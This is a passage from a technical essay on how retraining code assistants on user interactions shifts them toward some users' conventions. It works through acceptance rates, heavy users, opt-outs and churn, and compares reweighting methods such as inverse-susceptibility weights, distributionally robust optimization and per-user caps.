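If two groups of equal size see equally many suggestions and accept them at the rates of the least and most active GitHub users, 31.9% and 26.2%, the first group supplies 31.9/(31.9 + 26.2) = 55% of the records. If the first group is the newer developers and both groups are equally susceptible, the stable point in the running example is 0.47 instead of 0.50. If susceptibility is 0.6 for newer developers and 0.2 for the other group, the stable point is 0.57 instead of 0.60.

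Accepting more suggestions therefore helps newer developers only a little. With those susceptibilities, each of their records has half the influence of an experienced developer's, so they would need to supply two thirds of the records to match the experienced developers' total influence.

Susceptibility can also raise the number of records, since a user who gives way to conflicting suggestions accepts more of them. Suppose that 30% of suggestions match what users have in mind and that users accept 90% of those. A user with susceptibility s also accepts a share s of the other 70%, so their overall influence is proportional to

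(0.27 + 0.7s)(1 − s).

This is 0.27 for a user who never gives way. It peaks at about 0.34 when s is near 0.31, falls back to 0.27 when s is about 0.61, and reaches zero when s is 1. A moderately susceptible user therefore has more influence than one who never gives way, but only because so few suggestions match. If half of the suggestions matched and users accepted all the matching ones, any susceptibility above zero would reduce a user's influence.

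The number of suggestions a developer sees may also depend on how often they accept them. A company could use each developer's history to predict which suggestions they will accept, and hold back the rest. If it showed suggestions in proportion to past acceptance rates, those rates would affect both how many suggestions developers see and what fraction they accept, and the first group's share of the records would rise from 55% to 60%.

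This way of counting doesn't apply when a company trains only on accepted suggestions. The average acceptance A(x) then already includes each user's acceptance probabilities, so the only extra weight on a user is the number of suggestions they see.

### A few users account for most of the activity

Differences in use can matter far more than differences in acceptance. If one of two equal groups saw ten times as many suggestions as the other, and both accepted them at the same rate, the heavier users would supply 10/11, or 91%, of the records. With susceptibilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the running example would settle at 0.77 if experienced developers were the heavier users and at 0.30 if newer developers were. Seeing 91% of all suggestions would also be enough for newer developers' preference to prevail in the earlier example with completions X and Y, where they needed to see more than three quarters.

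The best public figures on uneven use come from Cursor, which became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Over four weeks, the top 10% of Cursor users accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption*. The average user in that group consumed almost 18 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

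Tokens are a poor measure of training data, however. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that 90% of Cursor's tokens are input, most of it existing code that the model reads. Lines of code are a better measure, and they are also distributed very unequally among users. Topoleski's *CFOs and the new economics of AI* reports that developers at the 99th percentile produced 46 times as many AI-assisted lines per day as the median active user. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the top 1% generate around 30,000 to 40,000 lines a week. Topoleski also reports that spending, tokens and AI-generated code were all more unequally distributed among Cursor users than income is in any country.

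These figures mostly reflect coding agents. Inline suggestions are probably spread more evenly, because a person has to be typing to see one, whereas one person can run several agents at once. Hollick found that 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Cursor reports that 81% of power users and 15% of the median band use subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. A tenfold difference is therefore ordinary for agents, but it may be too high for autocomplete.

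None of this shows whether heavy users are experienced. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that a typical expert's prompt to Claude Code led to more than five times as much output as a typical novice's. If experienced developers resembled those experts, and both groups sent equally many prompts, experienced developers would supply 84% of the text. They would then affect the stable point more than newer developers, even if they were more easily influenced. In the running example, with a susceptibility of 0.8 for experienced developers and 0.6 for newer ones, the stable point is 0.40 when both groups supply equal data and 0.64 when experienced developers supply 84%.

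The most engaged users in Hollick's data also had a larger share of their accepted changes in Rust, Go and TypeScript. All three languages have type annotations, so pooling everyone's records would overrepresent typed code even if heavy users did not especially favor annotations. A real assistant can detect a file's language, which limits the effect on suggestions in other languages. Heavy users probably have the most influence over conventions within these three languages.

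### Whose records a company can train on

A developer who uses an assistant all day can still have a data weight of zero, because some types of account are excluded from training. Under the April 2026 terms for Copilot, GitHub trains by default on interactions from its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not from Business and Enterprise plans. Student and teacher accounts are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

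Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* (undated) states that the company doesn't train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on, but may train on prompts, code and editor actions when it is off. Teams have Privacy Mode on by default, and their administrators can prevent members from turning it off (Cursor, *Privacy and data*, undated). People who sign up on their own choose a setting when they create the account (Martisiute, *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, 2026).

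| Account | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains only if the user leaves Privacy Mode off |
| Paid individual | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains only if the user leaves Privacy Mode off |
| Student or teacher | No training | No separate rule in the two privacy pages |
| Business or team | No training | No training by default |

A large employer with a strict style guide therefore can't shift the stable point if it pays for Copilot Business, except through code it publishes. Its developers still get suggestions that reflect other people's habits.

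In the year before those terms took effect, GitHub began training Copilot on interactions from Microsoft employees, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in several languages as a result. The individual plans bring in a broader mix of users, presumably including hobbyists, freelancers and open-source contributors. It is hard to tell whether this mix is easier to influence, because the data excludes businesses, which employ many experienced professionals, and students, many of whom are novices.

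Opting out could shift the stable point further. If half of the experienced developers in the running example opt out and all of the newer ones stay in, newer developers supply two thirds of the data, and the model settles at 0.50 instead of 0.60. The developers who opted out would still use the assistant, but it would suggest fewer annotations.

There is no public breakdown of who opts out. People who never look at their settings stay in Copilot's training data, and they may also check its suggestions less closely. If so, GitHub's default gives more weight to easily influenced users than an opt-in rule would. According to GitHub, opting out only stops future collection, so a user's earlier records could still affect retraining unless the user has them deleted.

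### How GitHub limits the effect of volume

The amount of data each user contributes matters most when a company trains directly on users' records. GitHub's November 2026 report, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, describes a less direct process. During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each training example, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. Rule-based checks first give 0 to any edit that is malformed or breaks code that compiled before. If the example calls for no edit, an attempt earns 1 only by proposing none. If it calls for an edit and the model proposes one, a general-purpose language model grades the proposal from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.8 earns the reward. If the model proposes nothing but the example contains an edit, a separate grader with a threshold of 0.5 is used.

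GitHub also chose the mix of examples. The first of its two training phases used 65,914 examples, many of them synthetic, for reinforcement learning, and counted 355 corrected examples of one rare error five times each. In such a mix, a developer who accepts ten times as many suggestions as another doesn't automatically get ten times the weight.

Acceptances still affect training through the grader. GitHub built an offline test from recorded editing situations, with equal numbers where the user had accepted a suggestion, where the user had rejected one, and where there was no edit. It ran the grader on these cases and compared the verdicts with what had happened. A coding agent then revised the grader's instructions, and GitHub repeated the process for 24 rounds. The cases the grader wrongly failed fell by 8.4%, and those it wrongly passed fell by 1.1%.

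Making the three sets equal controls how many acceptances and rejections the test contains, but not which users they come from. If GitHub drew cases at random from the two groups with acceptance rates of 31.9% and 26.2%, and counted every unaccepted suggestion as rejected, the first group would supply 55% of the accepted cases and 48% of the rejected ones. Users who accept readily would then influence what the grader passes slightly more than what it fails. This effect is much weaker than that of a tenfold difference in volume.

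Once GitHub has a promising model, it runs an experiment on live users and averages most results per user. How much this limits the influence of heavy users depends on the measure. For response length, GitHub averages over each user's responses first and then over users, so a heavy user counts no more than a light one. But the average number of accepted suggestions per user is the total divided by the number of users, so someone who accepts ten times as many suggestions still adds ten times as much to the average.

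GitHub, by contrast, caps one such total. It counts the characters each user accepted and hadn't reverted after 30 seconds, and again after five minutes, and limits each count to 35,000 characters per user. Someone who kept 350,000 characters would count the same as someone who kept 35,000. The cap and the per-user averages help GitHub decide which version to release, but they don't change anyone's weight in training.

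The number of records each user generates also depends on the editor. GitHub cut dismissals per user by 22.4% without changing the model, by preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing. Before that, a developer who disliked one suggestion could have generated several records by dismissing it repeatedly.

### When the mismatch drives users away

A user who leaves stops supplying data, so the next model may suit the remaining users better and people like the one who left even less. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop. Let Nₖ be the expected number of users in group k and Rₖ the group's average loss. Then

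Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + gₖ,

where ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and gₖ is the number of new users who arrive each round. The company retrains on whoever is there.

In their simplest example, one group's data are always −1 and the other's always +1. The model minimizes squared error, and a fraction ν(R) = e⁻ᴿ of each group stays, where R is that group's loss. With equal numbers in both groups, the model settles at 0, so each group has a loss of 1 and keeps about 37% of its users. When the same number of new users joins each group, the even split can last indefinitely, but only if nothing disturbs it.

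Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an even split is unstable if a change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses strongly enough. In this example their measure of that effect is 4, which is above the threshold of 2(1 − e⁻¹)e ≈ 3.4, so any small lead grows. A lead moves the model toward the larger group, whose members then stay at a higher rate. Each round multiplies a small lead by 3/e ≈ 1.10, so it doubles in about seven rounds.

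The model ends up at the larger group's value. New members keep joining the smaller group, so it never disappears, but its loss approaches 4 and only about 2% of its members stay from one round to the next. The larger group keeps nearly all of its members and continues to grow, so the smaller group's share of the data approaches zero.

Newcomers can also prevent one group from taking over. If the groups' data were at −1.2 and +1.2 instead, few users of either kind would stay. Newcomers of each kind arrive in equal numbers, so they would shrink a small lead by about 8% a round. A takeover therefore requires users to be unhappy enough to leave at different rates, but not so unhappy that almost everyone leaves.

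The loop can start even when the groups are balanced. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups, each with 1,000 users, started with similar, high accuracy under the same model. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, and after 500 rounds the other supplied almost none. Hashimoto and colleagues also show that the problem is worse when a model minimizes absolute instead of squared error, because the model then jumps to the majority's value as soon as there is a majority, and no retention function can make the even split stable. An assistant that always suggests the most common continuation would have much the same problem.

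Jin and colleagues give an example without newcomers, in which one group disappears completely. Members of group a always produce 1 and members of group b always produce 0, and group a starts with 70% of the users. Under squared error, the model's prediction is group a's share, p. Each round, that share changes by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + 0.1[p(t)² − (1 − p(t))²] = p(t) + 0.1[2p(t) − 1].

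At the start, group a's loss is 0.09 and group b's is 0.49, so group a's share rises to 74%. Its lead over an even split then grows by a fifth each round, taking its share to 79%, 85%, 91% and 99.8%. In the sixth round its share reaches 100%, where the rule has to stop. The stable point then fits all the remaining users, who are all in group a.

### Whether easily influenced users stay

In both examples, users' preferences stay fixed and the model doesn't influence what they write. If users drift toward the suggestions, the effect of users leaving depends on why they leave. They might leave because the model's suggestions differ from the code they end up writing, or from what they would have written unaided. A susceptible user could easily be content by the first standard but unhappy by the second.

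Suppose that newer developers supply 55% of the data, with susceptibilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and that the model has settled at 0.57 before anyone leaves. The distances from the model are:

| Why users leave | Newer developers' distance | Experienced developers' distance | Who leaves faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions differ from the code they end up writing | 0.15 | 0.18 | Experienced developers |
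| Suggestions differ from what they would write unaided | 0.37 | 0.23 | Newer developers |

Under the first rule, the model is the weighted average of what the groups write, so it is always closer to the group that supplies more data. Once easily influenced users supply more than half the data, their share grows as users leave. Under the second rule, newer developers' share would grow only if they supplied more than two thirds of the data. They supply 55%, so their share shrinks instead.

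The first rule seems more plausible for people who don't notice being influenced, and most participants in the experiments with biased writing assistants didn't notice. A developer with firm views about annotations is more likely to compare the suggestions with what they wanted to write. Newer developers might therefore stay because the suggestions match their finished code, while experienced developers leave because the suggestions don't match their habits. That combination would favor easily influenced users most. In the example, newer developers would be 0.15 from the model and experienced developers 0.23.

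The best evidence on who keeps using an assistant comes from Cui and colleagues' Microsoft experiment. By the end of the data, 81.6% of shorter-tenure developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-tenure ones. The shorter-tenure group was also more likely to be using it more than a month after starting. If everyone who tried Copilot saw the same number of suggestions, the shorter-tenure half would have supplied 54% of the accepted ones. Most of that lead comes from how many people tried Copilot, and a little comes from the small difference in acceptance rates. The shorter-tenure group's higher rate of continued use would increase the lead.

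This fits the common guess, but tenure at Microsoft doesn't measure susceptibility. Newer hires may have kept using Copilot because it helped them more, as the estimated gains in output suggest. The other comparisons don't show the same pattern. Junior and senior developers were about equally likely to continue. Developers who had been less productive before the experiment showed the clearest tendency to accept suggestions, yet they were, if anything, less likely to keep using the tool (p = 0.085).

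People may also avoid an assistant for reasons unrelated to its suggestions. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails several months later raised this to 42.5% within two weeks. Across the three companies that Cui and colleagues studied, around 30% to 40% of engineers never tried it. If developers with firm habits were overrepresented among them, some of the people who would have resisted the suggestions most had no influence on the model, because they produced no data.

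## Reweighting users in the training data

A company can multiply each user's records by a chosen weight before it trains the next model, but no weighting can recover the preferences of people who supply no data. When code drifts toward the suggestions, lowering the weight of the most easily influenced users makes the imbalance worse, although it would be the obvious correction if those users dominated the stable point.

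### What counts as a correct result

If every user should have an equal say, the model should settle at the plain average of users' baselines, which is 0.50 in the running example. One could also argue for an equal say per record, since someone who sees ten times as many suggestions also sees bad ones ten times as often. If experienced developers are those heavy users, this target is (0.2 + 10 × 0.8)/11 ≈ 0.75. Pooled retraining settles above both targets. With susceptibilities of 0.2 for experienced developers and 0.6 for the other group, it settles at 0.60 when the groups supply equal data and at 0.77 when experienced developers supply ten times as much.

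A company might also want to give experienced developers more weight, because they have seen more code fail and because newer developers may use an assistant partly to learn conventions. If annotations prevent bugs, leaving out half of them because half the users dislike them doesn't help those users.

Research on recommender systems gives this view some indirect support. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) sorted the users of three public datasets by how active they were and how popular their choices were. They then added a sample of users from each group to the training data and measured how well the model served a separate, random set of users. Adding very active users with unusual tastes improved overall recommendations the most in all three datasets. These users made up about a quarter of all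 users and supplied 38% to 45% of the interactions. Equally active users with mainstream tastes helped less, so volume alone doesn't explain the improvement.

But active users aren't necessarily more skilled. Pooled retraining gives more influence to people who supply a lot of data and ignore suggestions, so a developer with a stubborn bad habit gains as much influence as an expert with a good one. A company that wants skill to count should measure it, perhaps by how often reviewers send a developer's code back, and set the weights accordingly. Better still, it could test whether annotations prevent bugs. Where a convention is mostly a matter of taste, the case for giving experts a larger say is weak, and the calculations below use weights meant to give each user an equal say.

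### The weights that restore an equal say

When code drifts toward the suggestions, a user's influence on the stable point is proportional to wᵢ(1 − sᵢ). If the company wants user i to have a say of vᵢ, it therefore needs

wᵢ ∝ vᵢ/(1 − sᵢ).

For users to have equal influence on the stable point, each user's data must be weighted in proportion to 1/(1 − sᵢ), which gives more weight to more susceptible users. This weight is divided among the user's nᵢ records, so each record should count in proportion to 1/[nᵢ(1 − sᵢ)].

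In the running example, 1/(1 − s) is 2.5 for newer developers and 1.25 for experienced ones, which gives data weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and moves the stable point from 0.60 back to 0.50. If the company instead halved newer developers' weight relative to experienced developers', the data weights would be 1/3 and 2/3. Newer developers would then have a fifth of the influence on the stable point, which would be 0.68.

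The correction also removes the incentive to reject suggestions to gain influence. With the right weights, a group that becomes more resistant counts for less in the training data, so the stable point is the average baseline however susceptible each user is.

Recommender systems use a similar weighting. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes inverse propensity scoring, which weights an item by one over the probability of observing a user's interest in it. In the drift model, 1 − s is the probability that a piece of code shows what the user would have written unaided, so 1/(1 − s) is the same kind of weight. Both weights grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. At s = 1, none of the code shows what the user would have written unaided, so no weight can restore the user's influence.

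### What the correction costs

Weighting records unequally reduces the effective size of the sample, which a standard formula gives as (Σu)²/Σu², where u is the weight of each record. With susceptibilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and equal numbers of records, the effective sample is 90% of the actual one. With susceptibilities of 0.9 and 0.2, it falls to 62%. If experienced developers also supply ten times as many records, then even at 0.6 and 0.2 each newer developer's record must count 20 times as much as an experienced developer's, and the effective sample is only 20% of the actual one. A company with millions of records can accept this loss for a common convention, but perhaps not for a rarely used language.

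Reweighting also slows convergence, because more of the training signal comes from people who copy the model. With susceptibilities of 0.9 and 0.2, each round of pooled retraining leaves 55% of the distance to the stable point. With the corrected weights of 8/9 and 1/9, each round leaves 82%, so halving the distance takes about 3.5 rounds instead of 1.2.

Mistakes in estimating s are a more serious problem, especially when s is near 1. The next table shows the effect of misjudging one group's susceptibility by 0.05. The true susceptibilities are 0.9 for newer developers and 0.2 for experienced ones, and the correct stable point is 0.50.

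| Misjudged group | True s | Estimated s | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer developers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Newer developers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Experienced developers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Experienced developers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The company can estimate s by comparing successive releases, but the estimate gets worse as the model nears the stable point. In the running example, the first round of retraining moves the model by 6 percentage points and the third by about 1. If the company misjudges the change in a group's code by 0.2 points, the error in s is about 0.03 after the first round and 0.2 after the third.

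Switching the assistant off in a small random share of sessions would help, because a group's unaided code shows its baseline directly. At a stable point of 0.60, newer developers use A in 44% of cases with the assistant and 20% without it. They have moved 0.24 of the 0.40 between their baseline and the stable point, so s = 0.6. This method works even when the model isn't changing. The company could also train only on the unaided code, correct for volume, and avoid estimating s, but it would have to discard everything written in the other sessions.

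Another response to uncertainty is to plan for the worst case. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from an assumed map of how data respond to the model. They then choose the model with the lowest loss under the worst map within a set distance of the assumed one. This limits the damage if the company has misjudged how people respond, but it only protects predictive accuracy. A model can predict users' code accurately under every plausible response and still give some users less influence than others.

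### Why the observed loss hides the imbalance

Companies don't usually measure susceptibility, but they measure how well a model fits each group. If the group with less influence also had the higher loss, the company could raise the weight of whichever group the model fits worst.

At the stable point of 0.60, newer developers use A in 44% of cases and experienced developers in 76%. Both groups are 0.16 away from the model, so the squared gap is 0.0256. The squared gap between the model and what developers would write unaided is 0.16 for newer developers and 0.04 for experienced ones.

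| | Newer developers | Experienced developers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between the model and their code | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Squared gap between the model and their baseline | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The equality in the first row follows from using squared error, which makes the model settle at the average of what the groups write. When two groups supply equal amounts of data, that average is equally far from what each group writes, so they will look equally well served whatever their susceptibilities.

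The raw loss on individual records also includes variation that no single value of θ can predict. Scoring each case as 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.272 for newer developers and 0.208 for experienced ones. Raising the weight of the group with the higher loss would move in the right direction here, but only because newer developers' code happens to be a more even mix of the two conventions. If experienced developers' baseline were 0.50 instead of 0.80, the model would settle at 0.40, still twice as far from newer developers' baseline as from experienced developers'. The raw loss would then be 0.224 for newer developers and 0.256 for experienced ones, so the same method would give even more weight to experienced developers, who already had more influence.

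In one simulation in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022), a tool predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, and its predictions are equally reliable for two groups when the lender first trains it. Among applicants the tool rated as unlikely to become homeowners, loan officers then approve more from one group. Many of these people buy homes because they got the loan, so the tool's negative predictions become less reliable for that group, and a fair model looks unfair. A code assistant has the opposite problem, because its influence on users makes an unequal model look fair. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened under a specified decision, such as no loan. For a code assistant, the natural counterfactual is the code that someone would have written without it.

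Ordinary checks may also miss harm that reweighting causes. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports simulations in which reweighting most harmed small groups with a high baseline rate of the outcome, and the harm did not show up in overall accuracy or in measures of parity between groups. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting. If the assistant influences its users, the company should compute those error rates on code that users wrote without the assistant's help.

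### Protecting the group with the highest loss

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the best-known way to give badly served users more weight without knowing who they are. It minimizes the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the original data. Hashimoto and colleagues measure how far the reweighted data are from the original by the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between the new weights and 1. If the smallest group makes up at least a fraction α of users, limiting the divergence to (1/α − 1)² allows enough reweighting to protect every group. If α is 20%, the limit is 16.

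In practice, DRO sets a threshold η and minimizes the average of (loss − η)² over the examples whose loss exceeds η, ignoring the rest. In an example with 90% of users at −1 and 10% at +1, minimizing the average absolute error puts the model at −1, the majority's value. DRO puts it close to 0, the point equally far from both groups.

This target differs from giving each user an equal say, which would result in −0.8. Hashimoto and colleagues base their choice on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that institutions should do as well as possible for the worst-off group. They acknowledge the usual objections, including that the principle is extremely averse to risk. That objection has some merit for coding style, since it seems hard to justify a compromise that most users dislike in order to please a tenth of them.

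Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO on a text autocomplete system. They used 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They made five mixtures of these tweets, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90%, and trained two models on each mixture, one by ordinary training and one by DRO. These simple models predicted each word from the one before it.

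Hashimoto and colleagues assigned 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to the ten systems, with 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in the assigned dialect on a web keyboard with autocomplete, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how many users would stay in later rounds. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority group slightly worse off.

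This is good evidence that DRO can keep a minority from leaving. The experiment couldn't test for drift, because workers had to reproduce the tweets they were given and couldn't change their wording to suit the suggestions. Their comments also suggested they valued help with slang more than with common words, so even here the training loss didn't quite match what they wanted.

When applied to individual records, DRO pushes a choice between two conventions toward 0.50 whatever users prefer. In the running example, the model at 0.60 expects A more often than not, so the cases without A have the higher loss. DRO would count those cases more and push the model toward 0.50, which is the correct value here. In the variant where experienced developers' baseline is 0.50, the plain average of the baselines is 0.35, but DRO would push the model up from 0.40, away from that average.

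DRO also gives more weight to outliers, which engineers ignore when they want to protect a model from bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. A user who wanted more influence over the assistant could try writing code that it predicts badly.

### Keeping the loop stable

Weights that depend on the loss add another feedback loop, because each new model changes the losses that determine the next weights. In an example from Jin and colleagues, this prevents the model from settling. One group of users always produces 1 and the other always produces −1. While model θ is running, the first group makes up a fraction 0.5(1 + θ) of users, so each group's share grows as the model moves closer to what that group produces.

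The model starts at −0.2, and the first group starts at 40% of users. That group has the higher loss, so the company raises its weight to 60%, the most the example's DRO limit allows, and refits. The model moves to 0.2. The first group now makes up 60% of users and has the lower loss, so the company raises the other group's weight to 60%, and the model returns to −0.2. It alternates between the two values forever.

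The oscillation happens because the company chooses the weights based on the old model's losses and then fits the new model. DRO, as defined, chooses the weights and the model together. That would put the model at 0 in the first round, where both groups have the same loss, and it would stay there. A company that computes weights from last month's losses would still see the oscillation.

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that repeated DRO converges if ωε < γ/β. This is the usual condition with an extra factor ω, which measures how much the worst-case reweighting magnifies a change in the data. The smoothness and convexity conditions must also hold for the worst-case loss, and Jin and colleagues consider these requirements hard to verify. In a simulation with an 80–20 split, ordinary retraining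 had an accuracy of about 54% for the minority and 89% to 90% for the majority. DRO raised the minority's accuracy to 66% or 67%, but lowered the majority's to between 69% and 74% and also reduced overall accuracy.

Jin and colleagues propose a gentler rule. In each round, group s gets a weight proportional to

pₛ(1 + ρLₛ),

where pₛ is its share of the data, Lₛ is its loss in the previous round and ρ sets the strength of the correction. In the oscillating example, ρ = 0.5 takes the model from −0.2 to −0.07 and then −0.02, so it settles at 0.

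The general guarantee is that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1, with β̃ = (ρℓ̄ + 1)β.

Here ℓ̄ is the largest possible loss, and ε limits how strongly the next round's data react to the model and to the current data. If γ = β and no loss exceeds 1, the sensitivity must be below 1/2 without correction and below 1/3 with ρ = 1. A stronger correction therefore narrows the range of loops the theorem covers. The oscillating example has a sensitivity of 1 and falls outside that range, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

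Jin and colleagues tested this rule and two related penalties on the loss. On synthetic data with two groups whose targets centered on 0.3 and 0.7, the reweighting rule seemed to work best, and larger values of ρ gave smaller gaps between the groups. On credit records, where people also changed some of their data in response to the model, a penalty on each record's squared loss seemed to work better. They also tested the methods on images of handwritten digits with a small neural network, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The methods still reduced the gap, but some runs with ρ = 0.3 were unstable.

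The digit test changes only the size of each group. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that users in this kind of set-up are otherwise unchanged. The observed loss is then a fair measure of how badly the model serves a group, but not when users drift. If the company in the running example applied the rule to the squared gaps between the model and each group's code, both groups would have a loss of 0.0256 at 0.60, and the weights would stay equal.

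Using the gaps from users' baselines would help, but not enough. With ρ = 1, the model would settle at about 0.59. Even with an extremely large ρ, it would settle at 0.53, because the extra weight shrinks as the gaps become more equal. At 0.50 the gaps are equal, so newer developers would get no extra weight, although they need twice the weight there. A company that knows the baselines can also work out the susceptibilities, so it might as well use 1/(1 − s).

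### Counting each user's acceptances equally

When a company trains only on accepted suggestions, pooling the records usually makes one completion take over. A simple alternative is to count all of a user's accepted suggestions in a round as one unit, however many there are. If Rᵢ is the user's overall acceptance rate under the current model, each completion's share becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) Σwᵢaᵢ(x)/Rᵢ.

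wᵢ is the weight the company gives to user i. Dividing by Rᵢ means only the ratios between a user's acceptance probabilities matter. Someone who accepts X 9% of the time and Y 3% of the time has as much influence as someone who accepts them 90% and 30% of the time.

Suppose two equal groups accept the two completions with these invented probabilities:

| | Accepts X | Accepts Y | Overall rate with pooling | Overall rate with equal counting |
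|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% | 75% |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 25% |

Pooling ends with the assistant suggesting only X, because X's average acceptance rate is 0.55 and Y's is 0.35. Equal counting ends with X making up 75% of suggestions. At that share, group 1 accepts 75% of all suggestions and group 2 accepts 25%, so the multiplier for X is 0.5 × 0.9/0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.25 = 1, and the share stops changing.

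This update is older than code assistants. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, trace it to work on medical imaging and on investment. In the investment problem, a completion's share corresponds to the share of money in a stock, and a user's acceptance probability corresponds to the stock's growth in one possible state of the market. The update finds the portfolio with the highest average logarithm of growth. For an assistant, it therefore maximizes the average logarithm of users' acceptance rates,

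Σwᵢ log Rᵢ.

The multiplier for each completion is the slope of this average with respect to the completion's share, so completions that would raise the average faster gain share. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates the guarantee that the average never falls from one round to the next and approaches its maximum, if every completion starts with a positive share. According to Chu and Li, the gap to the maximum after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the last part of the approach can be slow.

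Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal amounts. In the example, going from 75% X to all X would raise group 1's acceptance rate by a fifth and lower group 2's by a fifth, so the company has no reason to move from 75%. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) connects the same objective to the Nash bargaining solution, a classic rule for dividing gains between parties, and describes it as a balance between the average and the worst-off. The objective is less extreme than DRO, but it lowers average acceptance from 55% to 50%.

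With equal counting, the accept-or-reject loop has the same form as the model by Falahati and colleagues in which each group always supplies its full share of choices. It also has the same limit, because a mild preference isn't enough for a completion to survive. If group 2 accepted Y with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, the assistant would eventually produce only X.

Equal counting also doesn't correct for susceptibility. In the running example, newer developers accept A with probability 0.68 and the alternative with probability 0.92, while experienced developers accept them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.36. The assistant still ends up suggesting only A under equal counting, because newer developers accept both options often and the ratio between their two rates is therefore small. Adding group weights of 2/3 for newer developers and 1/3 for experienced developers would bring A down to 78%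 of suggestions, and both groups would then accept 73% of what they saw. If the same weights were applied to pooled records, the two options would tie exactly and retraining would leave the model where it started.

### Limits on each user's records

Counting everyone as one unit gives a person with three accepted suggestions as much weight as one with three thousand, although three suggestions reveal little about anyone's preferences. A cap is a compromise. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, give user k a weight of

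min(nₖ/cap, 1),

where nₖ is the number of examples the user supplies. Below the cap, weight grows with volume, and above it everyone counts the same. They had next-word prediction on phone keyboards in mind, although they ran their experiments on Reddit posts. Each of the 763,430 users in the data had exactly 1,600 tokens, so everyone had a weight of 1 and the experiments didn't test what a cap does to uneven data.

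YouTube has used a stricter version, training its recommender on a fixed number of examples per user (Covington and Adams, 2016, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*). *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) reports that this stopped a small group of very active users from dominating the loss and improved results with live users.

*A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) uses a softer rule that weights a user with n interactions by 1/log(an + 1), where a is a setting. The rule is meant to help inactive users, whose preferences are harder to learn. Liu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for recommender systems, giving the most weight to active users with unusual tastes. The two approaches differ partly because they have different goals, and data that improve average recommendations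 don't necessarily come from the users the model serves worst.

To compare these rules in the running example, suppose that each newer developer supplies 100 records and each experienced developer 1,000, with susceptibilities of 0.6 and 0.2:

| Rule | Newer : experienced data weight | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 : 10 | 0.77 |
| Each record weighted by 1/log(n + 1) | 1 : 6.7 | 0.76 |
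| Cap of 500 records | 1 : 5 | 0.75 |
| Cap of 100 records | 1 : 1 | 0.60 |
| Cap of 100 records, then 1/(1 − s) | 2 : 1 | 0.50 |

The logarithm and the loose cap achieve little. The tight cap removes the effect of volume but not of susceptibility. If newer developers were the heavy users instead, the uncorrected model would settle at 0.30 (0.20 below the average baseline), and the tight cap would again bring it to 0.60 (0.10 above the baseline). A cap helps in both cases, but in the second it also gives the other group the greater influence.

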